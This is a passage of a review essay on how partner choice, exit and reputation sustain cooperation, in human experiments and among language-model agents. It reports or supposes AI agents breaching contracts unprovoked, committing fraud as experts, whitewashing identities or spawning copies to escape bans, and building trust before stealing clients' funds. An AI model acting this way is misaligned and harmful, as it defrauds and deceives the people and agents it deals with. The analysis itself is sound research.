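Reinforcement learners need many rounds to discover cooperation, whereas people in laboratory experiments play a few dozen at most, and many cooperate from the start. These experiments therefore mainly test whether partner choice can sustain existing cooperation.

### Networks that people can rewire

In *Dynamic Social Networks Promote Cooperation in Experiments with Humans*, Rand, Arbesman and Christakis (2011) recruited nearly 800 people online and put them in groups of 20 to 30, with each person linked to some of the others. In every round, people either cooperated, by paying to give points to everyone they were linked to, or defected, by giving nothing. Cooperation declined when the links stayed fixed, when the researchers reshuffled them every round, and when people could make and cut links only rarely. It stayed high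 when people could change their links often. People mostly cut links to defectors and made new ones to cooperators.

The Harvard Gazette's *Nice guys can finish first* (2011) adds that defectors were twice as likely to start cooperating after others had shunned them. Shunning may not fully explain the change, because players chose whom to shun and those people may have differed in other ways.

*Quality versus quantity of social ties in experimental cooperative networks* (Shirado, Fu and colleagues, 2013) reports an experiment on how much freedom to change partners is best. It placed 1,529 people in 90 networks with an average of 17 members. Cooperating cost 50 units (5 cents) per neighbour and gave each neighbour 100, so the benefit b was twice the cost c. In each of 15 rounds, the computer picked a fixed share of all possible pairs. One member of each chosen pair learned how the other had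 just behaved and could then make or cut the link between them. The experiment tested nine values of this share, called the rewiring rate, from 0 to 100%.

About 65% of people cooperated at first. Cooperation then declined at rates of 0, 30 and 100%, but held fairly steady at 70%.

At low rates, people wanted more links and accepted defectors to get them, so cooperators gradually became surrounded by defectors. The rules made each person treat all neighbours alike, so cooperators could not retaliate against one neighbour alone, and many gave up and defected against everyone.

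At very high rates, the network filled with links in the first rounds, including many between cooperators and defectors. Cooperators tried to cut those links, but defectors kept restoring them, and nobody could refuse a link. At a rate of 100%, chance decides in every round which member of a pair controls the link. If the cooperator always cuts it and the defector always restores it, the link exists half the time. Cooperators cut such links faster than defectors restored them only at rates from 70% to 90%.

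The curves that Shirado and colleagues fitted to people's reactions suggest that a small amount of sorting can stop cooperation from falling, so people don't have to isolate defectors completely. When 65% of neighbours cooperate, a cooperator has about a 24% chance of defecting in the next round, and a defector has about a 37% chance of cooperating. If 65% of the population also cooperates, cooperation falls by between two and three percentage points per round. But if links shifted so that just over 68% of people's neighbours cooperated, the losses and gains would balance.

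The best rate of rewiring probably depends on whether people can refuse a link. Wang, Suri and Watts (2012), in *Cooperation and assortativity with dynamic partner updating*, found that even slow rewiring helped a lot and that faster rewiring helped a little more. Shirado and colleagues note that both people had to agree to a new link in that experiment. With standard payoffs, cooperators sorted themselves mainly by not choosing or accepting defectors as partners, rather than by leaving them. Participants also played several sessions and could learn from one to the next, which may explain part of the difference.

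### Ties that nobody can cut

People can rarely drop everyone they deal with, and neither can an AI agent that depends on one supplier. Harrell, Melamed and Simpson (2018), in *The strength of dynamic ties*, tested networks in which only some ties could change. They placed 334 students in 20 networks, with the same costs and benefits as Shirado and colleagues. Students could treat each partner differently. After every three rounds, they could drop one partner and ask someone else, who could decline. In the mixed networks about half the ties were fixed, and students knew which. In half of the networks, students choosing a new partner also saw how often each candidate had cooperated. In the last three of 12 rounds, they cooperated this often:

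| Ties | Without reputations | With reputations |
|---|---|---|
| All changeable | 92% | 98% |
| Half changeable | 86% | 90% |
| All fixed | 70% | 73% |

In the mixed networks, students cooperated 88.5% of the time in changeable ties and 81.1% in fixed ones. Cooperation in these fixed ties was still significantly higher than in networks where all ties were fixed.

Fixed ties benefited just as much when nobody could see reputations, which suggests that students weren't treating their fixed partners well just to look good to new ones. Cooperation rose in both kinds of tie after each chance to change partners, and students who had just lost a partner cooperated more with everyone who remained. Harrell and colleagues conclude that good behaviour spills over from one kind of tie to the other. However, the effect of losing a partner appeared only in the next round.

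Jordan, Rand and colleagues (2013), in *Contagion of Cooperation in Static and Fluid Social Networks*, found that in networks where people could change their connections, selfishness spread between neighbours but cooperation did not. They suggest that cooperators retaliate against selfish neighbours even when doing so leaves them worse off.

Fixed networks did fairly well in the students' experiment, probably because a student could retaliate against one cheat without hurting anyone else. In the two online experiments, people could single out a neighbour only by cutting the link, which probably made partner choice look more valuable than it would be for agents that can treat each partner separately. The payoffs may also have made partner choice look more valuable. Rand, Nowak and colleagues, in *Static Network Structure Can Stabilize Human Cooperation*, found that fixed networks sustain cooperation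 if the benefit-to-cost ratio of cooperating is greater than the average number of neighbours. In the networks of Shirado and colleagues, the ratio was 2 and people started with about three neighbours, so a fixed network was likely to fail.

### Choice or information?

People in these experiments usually learned something about others' past behaviour when they chose partners. Cuesta, Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues (2015), in *Reputation drives cooperative behaviour and network formation in human groups*, suspected that this information, rather than the ability to choose partners, sustained cooperation. In their experiment, 243 people could cut any link and propose up to five new ones after each round. Depending on the session, they saw everyone's last five actions, last three, last one, or none. Cooperation lasted only when people saw at least one past action, and links between cooperators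 lasted longer when people saw more of them.

This shows that people can't choose well without information, but not that they need reputations. In the sessions without a record, people knew how many of their neighbours had cooperated but not which ones, so they couldn't recognize even those who had cheated them.

The students' results separate the two effects better, because students always knew how their own partners had treated them. When that was all they knew, letting them change partners raised cooperation from 70% to 92%. Adding reputations raised it to 98%. Some of that last increase may be chance, since cooperation in the fixed networks also differed by three points, even though nobody saw reputations there. However, these networks had at most 24 members, and reputation should matter more in a large market, where cheats can keep finding new partners.

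People in the experiment by Cuesta and colleagues judged others by a weighted average of their overall record and their latest action. The researchers suggest that online marketplaces should show a seller's latest conduct next to its average rating. This would help buyers notice a seller that builds a good record and then starts cheating, though a single mistake would also count for more.

More information doesn't always increase cooperation. Corten, Rosenkranz and colleagues (2016), in *Reputation Effects in Social Networks Do Not Promote Cooperation*, had 156 people play repeated two-person games in groups of six. Telling them the outcome of every game in their group, not just their own, did not make them cooperate more. Information that people have to pay for can even reduce cooperation when networks change, according to *Know Thy Neighbor*.

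### Walking away without a new partner

Leaving a partner both deters cheating and lets cooperators find each other. Wilson and Wu (2016), in *At-Will Relationships*, studied an exit that can only deter, because it leads to a fixed payment rather than to a new partner. Pairs of students ran a joint project, and each student could work or shirk. On average, each earned $1.47 per round if both worked and $1.15 if both shirked; if only one worked, that student earned $0.75 and the other $1.75. Students saw whether the project succeeded but not what their partner had done, and the project failed 2% of the time even when both worked. In most sessions, either student could end the partnership, after which both got the same fixed payment every round.

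With the option to leave, 62.6% of students worked in the first round, compared with 48.5% without it. The option helped even when leaving paid only $0.75. In theory, it should have made no difference at that amount, because mutual shirking paid more, so no self-interested student would leave. Students rarely left, but some may have feared that an angry partner would.

Better outside options led to more separations, not more cooperation. When leaving paid less than $1, pairs stayed together for 94% to 98% of rounds two to five. When it paid more than $1, they stayed together for only 74% to 79%. About half of the students or more were still cooperating in round five in the first case, and about 37% in the second. When leaving paid $1.35, self-interested partners should have separated immediately, yet 53% of students began by working. (Several of these payments were tried in only one session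 of 16 students, so differences between individual amounts mean little.)

The rules for splitting the money after a separation mattered more than the amount. When whoever ended the partnership got the larger share, most students left at the first opportunity, even though pairs who both left did worse than pairs who both stayed and shirked. When the larger share went to the partner who had been left, students separated less but spent more time shirking. Cooperation was highest when a neutral judge gave the larger share to whichever partner had cooperated more. That judge is a central authority, but the other two rules are simple enough for software to apply without one. A contract that returns a deposit to whoever cancels first could also lead AI agents to leave at the first opportunity.

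Fear of being left can also break up good partnerships. In *Better stuck together or free to go?*, Gaudeul, Crosetto and Riener (2017) let people leave a joint project and varied how hard leaving was. They report that people were better off overall when leaving was harder. When leaving was easy, too many people left, partly because they overestimated how likely their partner was to leave first.

Being able to move is not enough to sustain cooperation if people can't choose whom they end up with. In *Short-Range Mobility and the Evolution of Cooperation*, Antonioni, Tomassini and Sánchez (2015) let people move around a grid while playing the prisoner's dilemma with their neighbours, and found that this had no noticeable effect on cooperation. Groups of cooperators formed but broke up within a few rounds, because the cooperators at the edges got tired of being cheated and stopped cooperating.

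### Choosing between people and AI

*Humans learn to prefer trustworthy AI over human partners* (Jiang, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 975 people. In each round, a human selector with 10 points could ask two candidates a question and read their replies, then either keep the points or invest them in one candidate. The chosen candidate received 30 points and decided how many to return. In the mixed groups, half of the candidates were bots running on GPT-4o, a language model from 2024. Selectors met new combinations of anonymous candidates each round, so they could learn how bots or people tended to behave but couldn't track individuals.

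In the first experiment, nobody told selectors which candidates were bots. Bots returned 19.1 points on average and people 11.4, but selectors picked people in 45% of rounds and bots in 41%. The bots were easy to spot because their messages were more than twice as long as people's. A selector who always chose the longer reply would have picked a bot in 95% of the rounds that included one. Yet selectors expected similar returns from both, 13.7 points from bots and 12.8 from people, because they attributed some of the bots' generosity to people and some of people's selfishness to bots.

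In the second experiment, some groups saw labels identifying the bots. In the first two rounds, selectors in these groups chose people 53% of the time and bots 36%, although they expected bots to return at least as much. This seems to reflect a dislike of dealing with machines more than a mistaken belief about them. But the labels also helped selectors learn how much bots and people returned, and in the second half of the game they chose bots 54% of the time and people 39%.

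The third experiment lasted 18 rounds instead of 10. Labelled bots again came to be chosen more often than people. Unlabelled bots did too, receiving 50% of choices in the second half against 41% for people. But without labels, selectors also became more likely to keep their points rather than invest in anyone.

In the second experiment, people competing with labelled bots returned less over time, making up for being chosen less often by keeping more when they were chosen. Jiang and colleagues explain that a generous person would have improved the reputation of people in general but borne the whole cost alone. Partner choice gives an individual a reason to behave well only if others can tell that individual apart from the rest of its kind.

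### Worse terms under an AI label

An AI label can also affect the terms of a deal. In *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining* (Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri, 2026), 2,234 people bargained in groups of three over how to split 12 points. Any two could make a deal and leave out the third. Each player saw the others labelled "Human" or "AI", but every player was a person, and nobody knew their own label.

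In mixed groups, players with the AI label earned about 18% less per round. They took part in 83.5% of final deals, compared with 88.2% for players labelled human, and got less in those deals. The researchers attribute 71% of the gap to worse terms and 29% to exclusion. When players labelled human faced one opponent of each kind, their first offers already gave the "AI" less, 2.4 points compared with 3.3 for the "human".

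Exclusion may matter more than that split suggests. When a "human" faced one opponent of each kind and made a two-player deal, 63% of those deals were with the other "human". A player labelled AI therefore had a worse chance of finding another deal, and bargaining theory suggests that a player with poor alternatives will accept less. This could explain why players labelled AI earned less even in deals that included everyone, but the effect can't be measured from the deals alone, because they don't show what each player would have got by refusing.

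The gap didn't clearly shrink over ten rounds. The bots in the earlier experiments won selectors over by being more generous than people, while here players couldn't use the label to predict how someone would behave. Equal behavior did not remove the penalty, at least in so short a game. Describing the AI as acting for a person didn't help much either. The gap was £0.148 per round with that description and £0.160 when the AI was called independent, although Godazgar and colleagues can't rule out a small benefit. A person who sends an AI agent to negotiate with other people might therefore get a worse deal simply because it is an AI.

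### From short games to software agents

People avoid cheats when they can recognize them, and software agents should too, because doing so takes only self-interest. How cheating agents would respond to being avoided is less certain. Many people cooperate at the start, and some cooperate more after being dropped, even with partners who can't leave. A self-interested software agent could cooperate where partners can leave and cheat where they can't. Melamed, Simpson and Harrell (2017), in *Prosocial Orientation Alters Network Dynamics and Fosters Cooperation*, point out that earlier network results fit two explanations. Selfish people may cooperate to attract partners, or being able to change partners may increase cooperation only because many people already care about others. If the second is right, we can learn little from those results about agents that care only about their own payoff.

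Fast search makes an AI market resemble the networks with very high rewiring rates, in which defectors restored links as quickly as cooperators cut them. A service that accepts every request has the same problem as the people who couldn't refuse a link. A service that screens its customers is closer to the experiment in which both sides had to agree, where faster change did no harm. But screening works only if the service can recognize a cheat that returns. The experimenters gave each person one identity per game, and students who lost all their partners were out until the next phase. A software agent might send a copy of itself instead, so these experiments probably overstate how much being dropped would deter it.

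Copies also complicate what people learn from a label. The bots in Jiang and colleagues' experiments behaved alike because they ran on one model with the same basic instructions. If one bot in five were instructed to return nothing, the average return from bots would fall from 19.1 to about 15.3, still well above the 11.4 that people returned. With two in five, it would fall to about 11.5. Selectors who judged candidates only by the label would still do slightly better by choosing bots, and each bot with that instruction would keep all 30 points whenever they picked it.

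## What do language-model agents do when they can choose their partners?

Unlike the reinforcement learners, language-model agents start their first round with habits from training, and one line in a prompt can change how they play. So when an agent cooperates, it may be trying to keep its partner, but it may also cooperate with everybody or be following a hint in its instructions. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would have to run the same agents with and without an option to leave, and nobody appears to have published such an experiment. Existing studies do show how agents decide whom to keep and whom to drop.

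### Opinions, gossip and links

In *Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs*, Ren, Fu and colleagues (2026) built RepuNet, a system that prompts agents to form opinions of one another and decide whom they want to meet again. Their 20 agents ran on GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024. The instructions, printed in the appendix to a longer version with the same title (2025), required ten agents to favour their own gains, "even at the expense of others", and ten to be altruistic.

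After each encounter, an agent writes a short description of its partner and gives it a score from −1 to 1. It also updates a description of itself, based on its instructions and what just happened. It then decides whether to add the partner to its list of possible future partners or, if the partner is already listed, whether to remove it.

An agent can also gossip about a partner to a listener of its choice. The listener rates the gossip's credibility on a five-point scale, taking into account the gossiper's reputation and how much earlier gossip the listener found unreliable. It then revises its opinion of the agent being discussed and may end their partnership. The listener can't add an agent it has never met, so gossip can't start a partnership.

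The agents played three games. One was a prisoner's dilemma, and another asked them to join an energy-saving programme that helps everyone but is inconvenient. In the third, an investor handed over money, which doubled, and a trustee could then keep or break its promise about how to split it. Over the last five rounds, agents cooperated this often:

| | Prisoner's dilemma | Energy saving | Investment |
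|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 93% | 85% | 98% |
| Without gossip | 90% | 81% | 96% |
| Without reputations | 46% | 29% | 26% |
| Without either | 9% | 19% | 17% |

The paper's text reports cooperation below 20% without reputations, which doesn't match its table, and those results varied widely from run to run. In the prisoner's dilemma, Qwen3 plus and Gemini 2.5 Flash both reached 95% cooperation with the full system, compared with 10% and 25% without it.

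These differences are too large to come from the personalities. If all agents played equally often, even the selfish ones cooperated at least 86% of the time when the overall rate was 93%, and the altruistic ones cooperated at most 18% of the time when it was 9%.

It is much less clear that partner choice made the difference. Agents without the system also formed links, although these were sparse in the prisoner's dilemma and indiscriminate in the energy game. Ren and colleagues never tested reputations without partner choice. With reputations, cooperators clustered and cut off defectors, but reputations could also have raised cooperation through the prompts, which tell agents to judge themselves and others partly on their inclination to help and cooperate. An agent that has to grade itself on this after every encounter may start cooperating even if no other agent can cut ties with it.

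Gossip added only two to four percentage points. One reason may be that about 90% of it was positive, though Ren and colleagues measured this only in the energy game. Praise can help an agent decide which partners to keep, but it doesn't identify the ones to leave. With only 20 agents, most also soon had their own experience to rely on.

### Eight agents on a changing network

Fardnia, Seyedin and colleagues (2025) gave their agents less information in *Social Behavior Among Autonomous AI*. Eight agents started with $1 each and played 16 rounds of a public goods game. Cooperating cost an agent 5 cents per neighbour and gave each neighbour 10 cents. After each round, the computer picked a neighbour or a stranger at random and showed the agent what that player had just done. The agent then decided whether to keep or remove its link to a neighbour, or whether to add a link to a stranger.

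The researchers used three kinds of starting network. Some groups contained two agents from each of four models, and others ran on a single model. The ranges below cover the three networks:

| Model | Cooperation in mixed groups | Cooperation in single-model groups |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral | 94–100% | 100% |
| Llama3 | 87–97% | 86–100% |
| Gemma3 | 44–81% | 19–76% |
| Phi3 | 28–37% | 32–43% |

Groups of Mistral or Llama3 agents tended to gain links, while groups of Gemma3 agents lost them. Partner choice should produce this pattern, since agents keep their links to cooperators and cut their links to defectors.

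The mixed groups fit that account less well. In the network that began with the most links, agents had on average 6.5 of a possible seven neighbours from the third round on, which means 26 of the 28 possible links existed. Thirteen of the 28 involve at least one of the two Phi3 agents, so with only two links missing, at least 11 of those 13 must have been in place. The other agents therefore did little to avoid the Phi3 agents, although the Phi3 agents defected 72% of the time.

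The study also has no comparison group with fixed links, so it can't show that choosing partners caused any of the cooperation. Mistral agents almost always cooperated and might well have done so on a fixed network. All four models are small and old, and newer ones may behave differently.

Fardnia and colleagues found the most cooperation on random networks. In mixed groups, the cooperation rate was 76% on random networks, compared with 66% and 70% on the other two network types. They attribute the difference to the random structure. But agents on the random networks also started with the fewest neighbours, 2.5 on average, so cooperating required them to give up less. That might explain the difference just as well.

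### Gossip without exit

In *Talk, Judge, Cooperate*, Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026) mostly studied agents that could not refuse or leave a partner. In their main game, nine agents meet in random pairs, and no pair meets twice. One agent in each pair, the donor, can give up 1 unit to give the other 5. The recipient then publishes a comment on the donor, which later donors can read before deciding whether to help the agent it describes.

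An agent can therefore only change how it treats its partner. Withholding help leaves both agents with nothing, just as refusing to deal would, but other agents may mistake it for cheating. This happened to the tit-for-tat learners studied by Anastassacos and colleagues.

All agents were prompted to maximize their own long-run payoff. The paper classes four of the models as reasoning models because they work through a problem before answering. These four never helped when there were no comments, but helped in 69% to 100% of rounds when there were.

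At least some of the agents were responding to incentives. The paper proves that comments can sustain cooperation if γ ≥ c/b, where γ is how much an agent values the next round relative to this one. With b = 5 and c = 1, the threshold is 0.2. DeepSeek-V3.1 in its reasoning mode never helped when the prompt set γ at 0.1, but it helped in 80% of rounds at 0.5 and in every round at 0.99.

GPT-4o mini, the model used in most of the RepuNet runs, almost always helped at all three values. It also helped in 96% of rounds when it was told that the game would end after 36 rounds. Self-interested agents should never help in that case, and the reasoning models almost never did. In the open-ended game without comments, GPT-4o mini helped in only 36% of rounds. So it responded to the comments, but not to whether they could affect its payoff. A similar response may explain RepuNet's high cooperation rates.

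Zhu and colleagues also ran a market in which buyers could refuse to trade. Six sellers chose between high and low quality, and six buyers chose an expensive customized product, a cheap standard one or nothing. An appendix describes buyers as selecting their seller, but in the prompts the game had already matched them with one. With public reviews, sellers running on DeepSeek-V3.1 in reasoning mode raised their share of high-quality goods from 11% to 99%, and buyers' share of customized purchases rose from 8% to 95%. The results don't show how often buyers refused, so it's unclear whether the threat of refusal mattered.

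Honesty didn't always raise sellers' earnings in this market. Sellers running on Kimi-K2 also delivered high quality 99% of the time, but buyers chose the customized product only 38% of the time. These sellers earned 0.76 per round, less than the 1.05 they earned without reviews.

### What agents base their choices on

Ren and colleagues ask RepuNet's agents for a reason whenever they add or drop a partner, but don't analyse the answers. Fardnia and colleagues limited their agents to one-word replies. Zhu and colleagues publish agents' explanations of whether to help, not whether to leave, but these show how agents think about losing future help. An agent running on o4-mini reasoned that defecting would save it 1 now but lose it about 5 each time it was a recipient. One running on Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite refused to help because it saw no way for others to reward or punish it later, overlooking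 the comments.

An explanation like this may not give the real cause of a decision, since a language model can write a plausible reason for either move. *CoopEval* (2026) sorts agents' explanations into types such as reciprocity and concern for total welfare, and the same sorting would be useful for decisions to leave. A stronger test is to change the factor the agent cites and see whether its decision changes, as Zhu and colleagues did with γ.

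Agents may also choose partners for reasons that have little to do with honesty. *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (2026) studies buyers who hire experts because the experts know better which service the buyers need. In repeated dealings, the buyers chose mostly by price, and the experts got away with widespread fraud. Private reputations helped only a little. In *Not Birds of a Feather* (2026), personality influenced how agents chose among equally capable partners. Conscientious agents mostly recruited vigilant or open agents rather than other conscientious ones. If buyers choose by price or personality, a seller that cheats loses little business, even when buyers can easily leave.

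Agents may not use what they know about a partner. In *NetworkGames* (2025), deleting the record of past rounds between two agents barely changed overall cooperation, which stayed at about 49%. Removing information about what neighbours in general were doing cut cooperation from about 45% to 25%. The agents seem to have followed their neighbours' general behaviour more than their own experience with a partner, which would make them poor at deciding which partner to leave.

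*Reproducible Social Structure Emerges From Free-Form Interaction Among LLM Agents* (2026) points out that most network experiments also give agents a list of candidates, so the agents don't have to search. In its experiment, 50 agents decide whether to contact anyone, whom to contact, and which of three platforms to use. This is closer to an open market, where an agent's outside option depends partly on how well it searches.

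### After one bad round

The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes early work in which GPT-4, a model from 2023, defected for good after its partner defected once, even if the partner cooperated afterwards. *SODE* (Jung, Oh and colleagues, 2026) found, by contrast, that small models trained mainly to follow instructions were reluctant to retaliate and easy to exploit. Small reasoning models tended to give up long-run cooperation for immediate gains. A short reminder to maximize their total payoff across all rounds made several of them reciprocate more.

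More capable agents seem to respond to cheating by cheating back. In *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (2026), where agents act as customers and suppliers under a contract, the more capable agents answered a breach with a breach in 89.5% to 100% of the relevant games. They also breached contracts unprovoked. OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol did so in 90% of games, typically by withholding the last payment once all the goods had arrived, which leaves the supplier nothing to withhold in return except future business.

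None of these agents could leave for a new partner, and having that option would change the effects of being unforgiving. Two agents that can't separate may defect against each other forever after one mistake, whereas agents that can leave lose only that partnership. Those losses still add up. Suppose each agent in the data swap accidentally sends a bad file in 5% of rounds. With δ = 0.9, a pair that splits up after the first bad file lasts 5.3 rounds on average instead of ten, and both agents then need another trust-building phase.

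Agents may also leave when nobody has wronged them. In *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group* (2026), a standing invitation from another group drew away 24% to 80% of agents whose own group had treated them well, compared with 1% to 7% without the invitation.

### The same game in other words

With a neutral prompt, the agents in Fardnia and colleagues' study cooperated 65% of the time. This rose to 93% when the prompt told them to maximize society's wealth, and to 89% when it told them to maximize their *own* wealth, even though defecting earns more in any single round. The agents may have worked out that cooperators keep their links, or any mention of wealth may have made them think of the gains from cooperating, but they gave only one-word answers, so we can't tell which.

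*Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (2025) found that switching a prisoner's dilemma prompt from English to Vietnamese often reversed how models behaved. *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (2026) tests for such effects by keeping a ten-round prisoner's dilemma fixed while varying the agents' personas, the wording of the rules and the format of their memory, with 30 runs of each version. Studies of partner choice need the same check, because a prompt that mentions leaving may affect agents through its wording as well as through the incentive it describes.

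### A test that would isolate the effect of exit

High cooperation in a group that can change partners is weak evidence on its own that partner choice causes it, because many models cooperate regardless. *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026) compares games with a fixed partner and games with shuffled partners. People cooperated 56.1% of the time with a fixed partner and 28.5% with shuffled partners. Most models cooperated about as much or more with shuffled partners, and Phi's rate was 28% with a fixed partner and 50% with shuffled ones.

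A controlled experiment would keep the models, payoffs and information about partners the same across conditions and vary only the rule for separating. In one condition pairs would stay together, and in another either agent could leave. In a third, researchers would split pairs at random, as often as agents left in the exit condition. Without this third condition, researchers couldn't tell whether an effect came from choosing partners or just from changing them. Cooperation varied widely by model in the groups that Fardnia and colleagues studied, so the experiment should include several models as well as several wordings.

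Scripted partners would make the test sharper. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026) uses them in a group game, where one model plays beside five partners that follow fixed rules. Suppose an agent plays the data swap with δ = 0.9 against partners that cooperate until it cheats them. Staying honest is worth 20, as before. What cheating is worth depends on what happens next:

| After the agent cheats | Value of cheating |
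|---|---|
| The partner stays and defects from then on | 3 |
| The partner leaves, and a new one arrives after one empty round | 15.8 |
| The partner leaves, and a new one arrives at once | 30 |

A self-interested agent that understands the rules should cheat only when a new partner arrives immediately. If an agent cooperates equally in all three cases, fear of being left is not the reason. If the agent is also free to leave, the scripted partner could send one bad file and then go back to good ones. This would show how often an agent abandons a partner over one mistake, and whether it is less likely to leave when finding a replacement takes longer.

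## Can a cheater escape by taking a new identity?

An agent that loses a partner by cheating loses little if its next partner has never heard of it. A slow start to every partnership is one remedy, and reputation is another. Suppose that new partners cooperate at once, but with probability q a cheat's record follows it, and then nobody deals with it again. Starting over is now worth N = (1 − q)S, and the condition for cooperation, δ(S − N) ≥ c, becomes

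q ≥ c(1 − δ)/(δ(b − c)).

In the running example, q has to be at least about 6%. An agent gains 1 by cheating and loses 18 if it is excluded, so other agents only need to hear about one cheat in eighteen. With b = 1.5, an agent has less future business to lose, so q has to be at least 22%.

The required q is this low only because exclusion is permanent. In the running example, q has to be 8.5% if a bad record keeps a cheat out for ten rounds, and 56% if it keeps the cheat out for only one.

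Whitewashing, or dropping an identity with a bad record and returning under a new one, lowers q because records attach to names. If 80% of victims report the cheater but other agents link its new name to its old one only 5% of the time, q is 4%, which is too low to deter cheating even in the running example.

A ban on a name is also much weaker than a ban on its owner. Suppose a cheater whose new name is recognized loses one round and then tries other names until one passes. The condition becomes δbq ≥ c, so others have to recognize a new name at least 37% of the time, or 74% with b = 1.5. These figures match the search model's figures for how often an agent must fail to find a partner, because in both cases each failure loses the cheater one round.

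### Why newcomers pay for other agents' cheating

*The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) describes a woman who invented an eating disorder and an abusive boyfriend to win sympathy in an online support group. When the group found out and expelled her, she joined other groups with new stories, the last of which was that she was dying of AIDS.

In their model, agents meet a random partner in every period and can look up each name's full history. After each period, some agents leave and an equal number of newcomers replace them. The payoffs are those of the data swap with b = 2 and c = 1. If names are permanent, everyone can cooperate with newcomers and defect only against established agents that have misbehaved. This strategy sustains full cooperation as long as agents stay for at least two periods on average. If new names are free, the strategy fails because a cheater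 can return as a newcomer.

Two other rules would let agents trust newcomers. Everyone could defect forever after a single defection anywhere, or everyone could distrust newcomers only in the period after an established agent has misbehaved. Both rules work in theory, but they fail if a few agents are malicious or someone occasionally makes a mistake. Friedman and Resnick prove that under those conditions, no equilibrium in a large population achieves substantially more cooperation than one in which newcomers "pay their dues" by accepting bad treatment from established agents.

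In the data swap, a newcomer's dues could be to send good records and receive junk. The newcomer would get −1 instead of 2 and the established agent 3 instead of 2, so together they would make 2 units instead of 4. (In a trust-building phase, they would make none.) If agents last ten rounds on average and meet at random, about 18% of pairs combine a newcomer with an established agent. The market then loses about 9% of its value, provided that all other pairs cooperate. An honest agent that stays long enough recovers part of its dues from later newcomers, but one that comes for a single trade recovers nothing.

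An entry fee for each new name would let others trust newcomers immediately. It works like the gifts discussed earlier, so it has to be at least 1.11 in the data swap, but it wastes nothing because somebody receives the money. A registration process that only takes up time is wasteful. But a fee keeps out agents with little to gain. With b = 1.5, each swap is worth only 0.5, so an agent that needs fewer than three swaps stays away, although admitting it would have harmed nobody. Better recognition of whitewashers would reduce the fee. In the running example, a fee of 0.51 is enough if others expose 3% of whitewashers and ban their owners permanently.

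Friedman and Resnick propose a name that its holder cannot replace. An issuer would give each person one certificate for each "arena", such as a marketplace or a set of support groups, and standard encryption would keep the certificate from being linked to the person's real identity. The whole arena could then shut out a cheater without anyone learning who it was. They argue that people would choose these certificates if given the option, because holding one commits them to letting their reputation spread.

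To adapt the proposal to AI agents, the issuer would have to give certificates to the people or firms that own the agents and count all of an owner's agents as one participant. A certificate for each running program would achieve nothing, since an owner can start another copy.

### Letters that nobody can check

A whitewasher loses its good record along with its bad one, so a market can also discourage whitewashing by treating agents better when they can show evidence of good behavior. *Voluntarily Separable Prisoner's Dilemma with Reference Letters* works out how little evidence they need. In each round of cooperation, partners give each other a letter that is valid only in the next round. Strangers can see that an agent has a letter but learn nothing else from it. If two strangers both have letters, they cooperate at once. Otherwise, they begin with a trust-building phase.

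An agent whose partner drops out of the market may therefore be able to skip the slow start with its next partner, but an agent that has just cheated cannot, because its victim gives it no letter. Partners also give no letters during the trust-building phase. If they did, an agent could defect for one round, collect its letter and exploit the next partner that trusted it.

Reference letters bring a modest benefit. With the payoffs of the data swap, one round of trust-building and a 95% chance that an agent survives each round, the paper's formulas imply that about 45% of agents looking for a partner have a letter, so about a fifth of new pairs skip the slow start. A new agent can expect to earn 36.9 over its lifetime, compared with 36.1 without letters and 40 if everyone always cooperated. Giving a letter is free in this version, but Fujiwara-Greve, Okuno-Fujiwara and Suzuki (2012), in *Voluntarily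 separable repeated Prisonerʼs Dilemma with reference letters*, find that partners may provide letters voluntarily even at some cost.

The model assumes that the writer of a letter and its holder are different parties. Someone who owns two software agents could have them vouch for each other, which is a small Sybil attack. Identities that are easy to create can therefore make good records unreliable as well as bad ones.

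### When a good name is worth betraying

In the data swap, a cheater always gains 1. But an agent with a good reputation attracts more business and may hold more of its clients' money. Gatta and colleagues study an agent whose volume of business v rises with its average score and the depth of its record. In each round, the agent either earns a fee f on every unit it handles, or takes a share θ of the whole volume, pays to re-enter the market and starts again with a poor record.

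The condition for honesty is simplest when reputations change very slowly. Let β be the weight that the agent gives to the next round relative to this one, and R the value of a fresh start minus the cost of re-entry. Honest business is worth fv/(1 − β) and betrayal is worth θv + R, so the agent stays honest if

(f/(1 − β) − θ)v ≥ R.

This leaves out what the agent spends on quality, which is zero in the limiting case. A better reputation raises v, and with it both the value of honesty and the gain from betrayal. The sign of the bracket shows which grows faster. In the numerical examples of Gatta and colleagues, the fee is usually 6% and the agent can steal 70% of what it handles. Future fees are worth 1.2 per unit of business when β = 0.95, which is more than the 0.7 the agent can steal, so a better reputation makes it more honest. When β = 0.9, they are worth only 0.6, so a better reputation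 makes betrayal more tempting.

Suppose also that a fresh identity attracts 1 unit of business per round and the best-known agents attract 100:

| | Re-entry is free | Re-entry costs 5 |
|---|---|---|
| β = 0.95 | Honest if it handles more than about 27 | Always honest |
| β = 0.9 | Never honest | Honest if it handles less than about 45 |

The most troubling case is the bottom right cell, where an agent deals honestly while it is small, then runs off with its clients' money once they trust it with enough. A long clean record is therefore no reassurance, and raising the cost of re-entry only raises the amount at which the agent leaves. The table also somewhat overstates how well reputation deters cheating, because it shows the limiting case in which a new identity never grows. Agents that can rebuild a good name quickly lose less by starting again.

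A deposit that the agent forfeits if it cheats can reverse the effect. Suppose β = 0.9, the agent deposits 30% of the volume it handles, and tying up this money costs it 3% of the deposit per round. Honest business is then worth 0.51 per unit and betrayal 0.40, before counting the fresh start. A deposit of about 14% would make them equal.

A deposit can be too large. If tying up money costs more than 1 − β per round, here 10%, a larger deposit reduces the value of honest business by more than it reduces the gain from betrayal. Gatta and colleagues show that, under their assumptions, this never makes an honest agent cheat. But they find that honest agents put less effort into quality when deposits are larger, which is a reason to set the deposit no higher than is needed to keep agents honest.

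A cheater with a long record does better to keep its identity if one bad rating barely lowers its score. Gatta and colleagues find that betrayal generally benefits an agent in more situations when it can keep its old name with a damaged score than when it has to start over.

### What public ratings are worth

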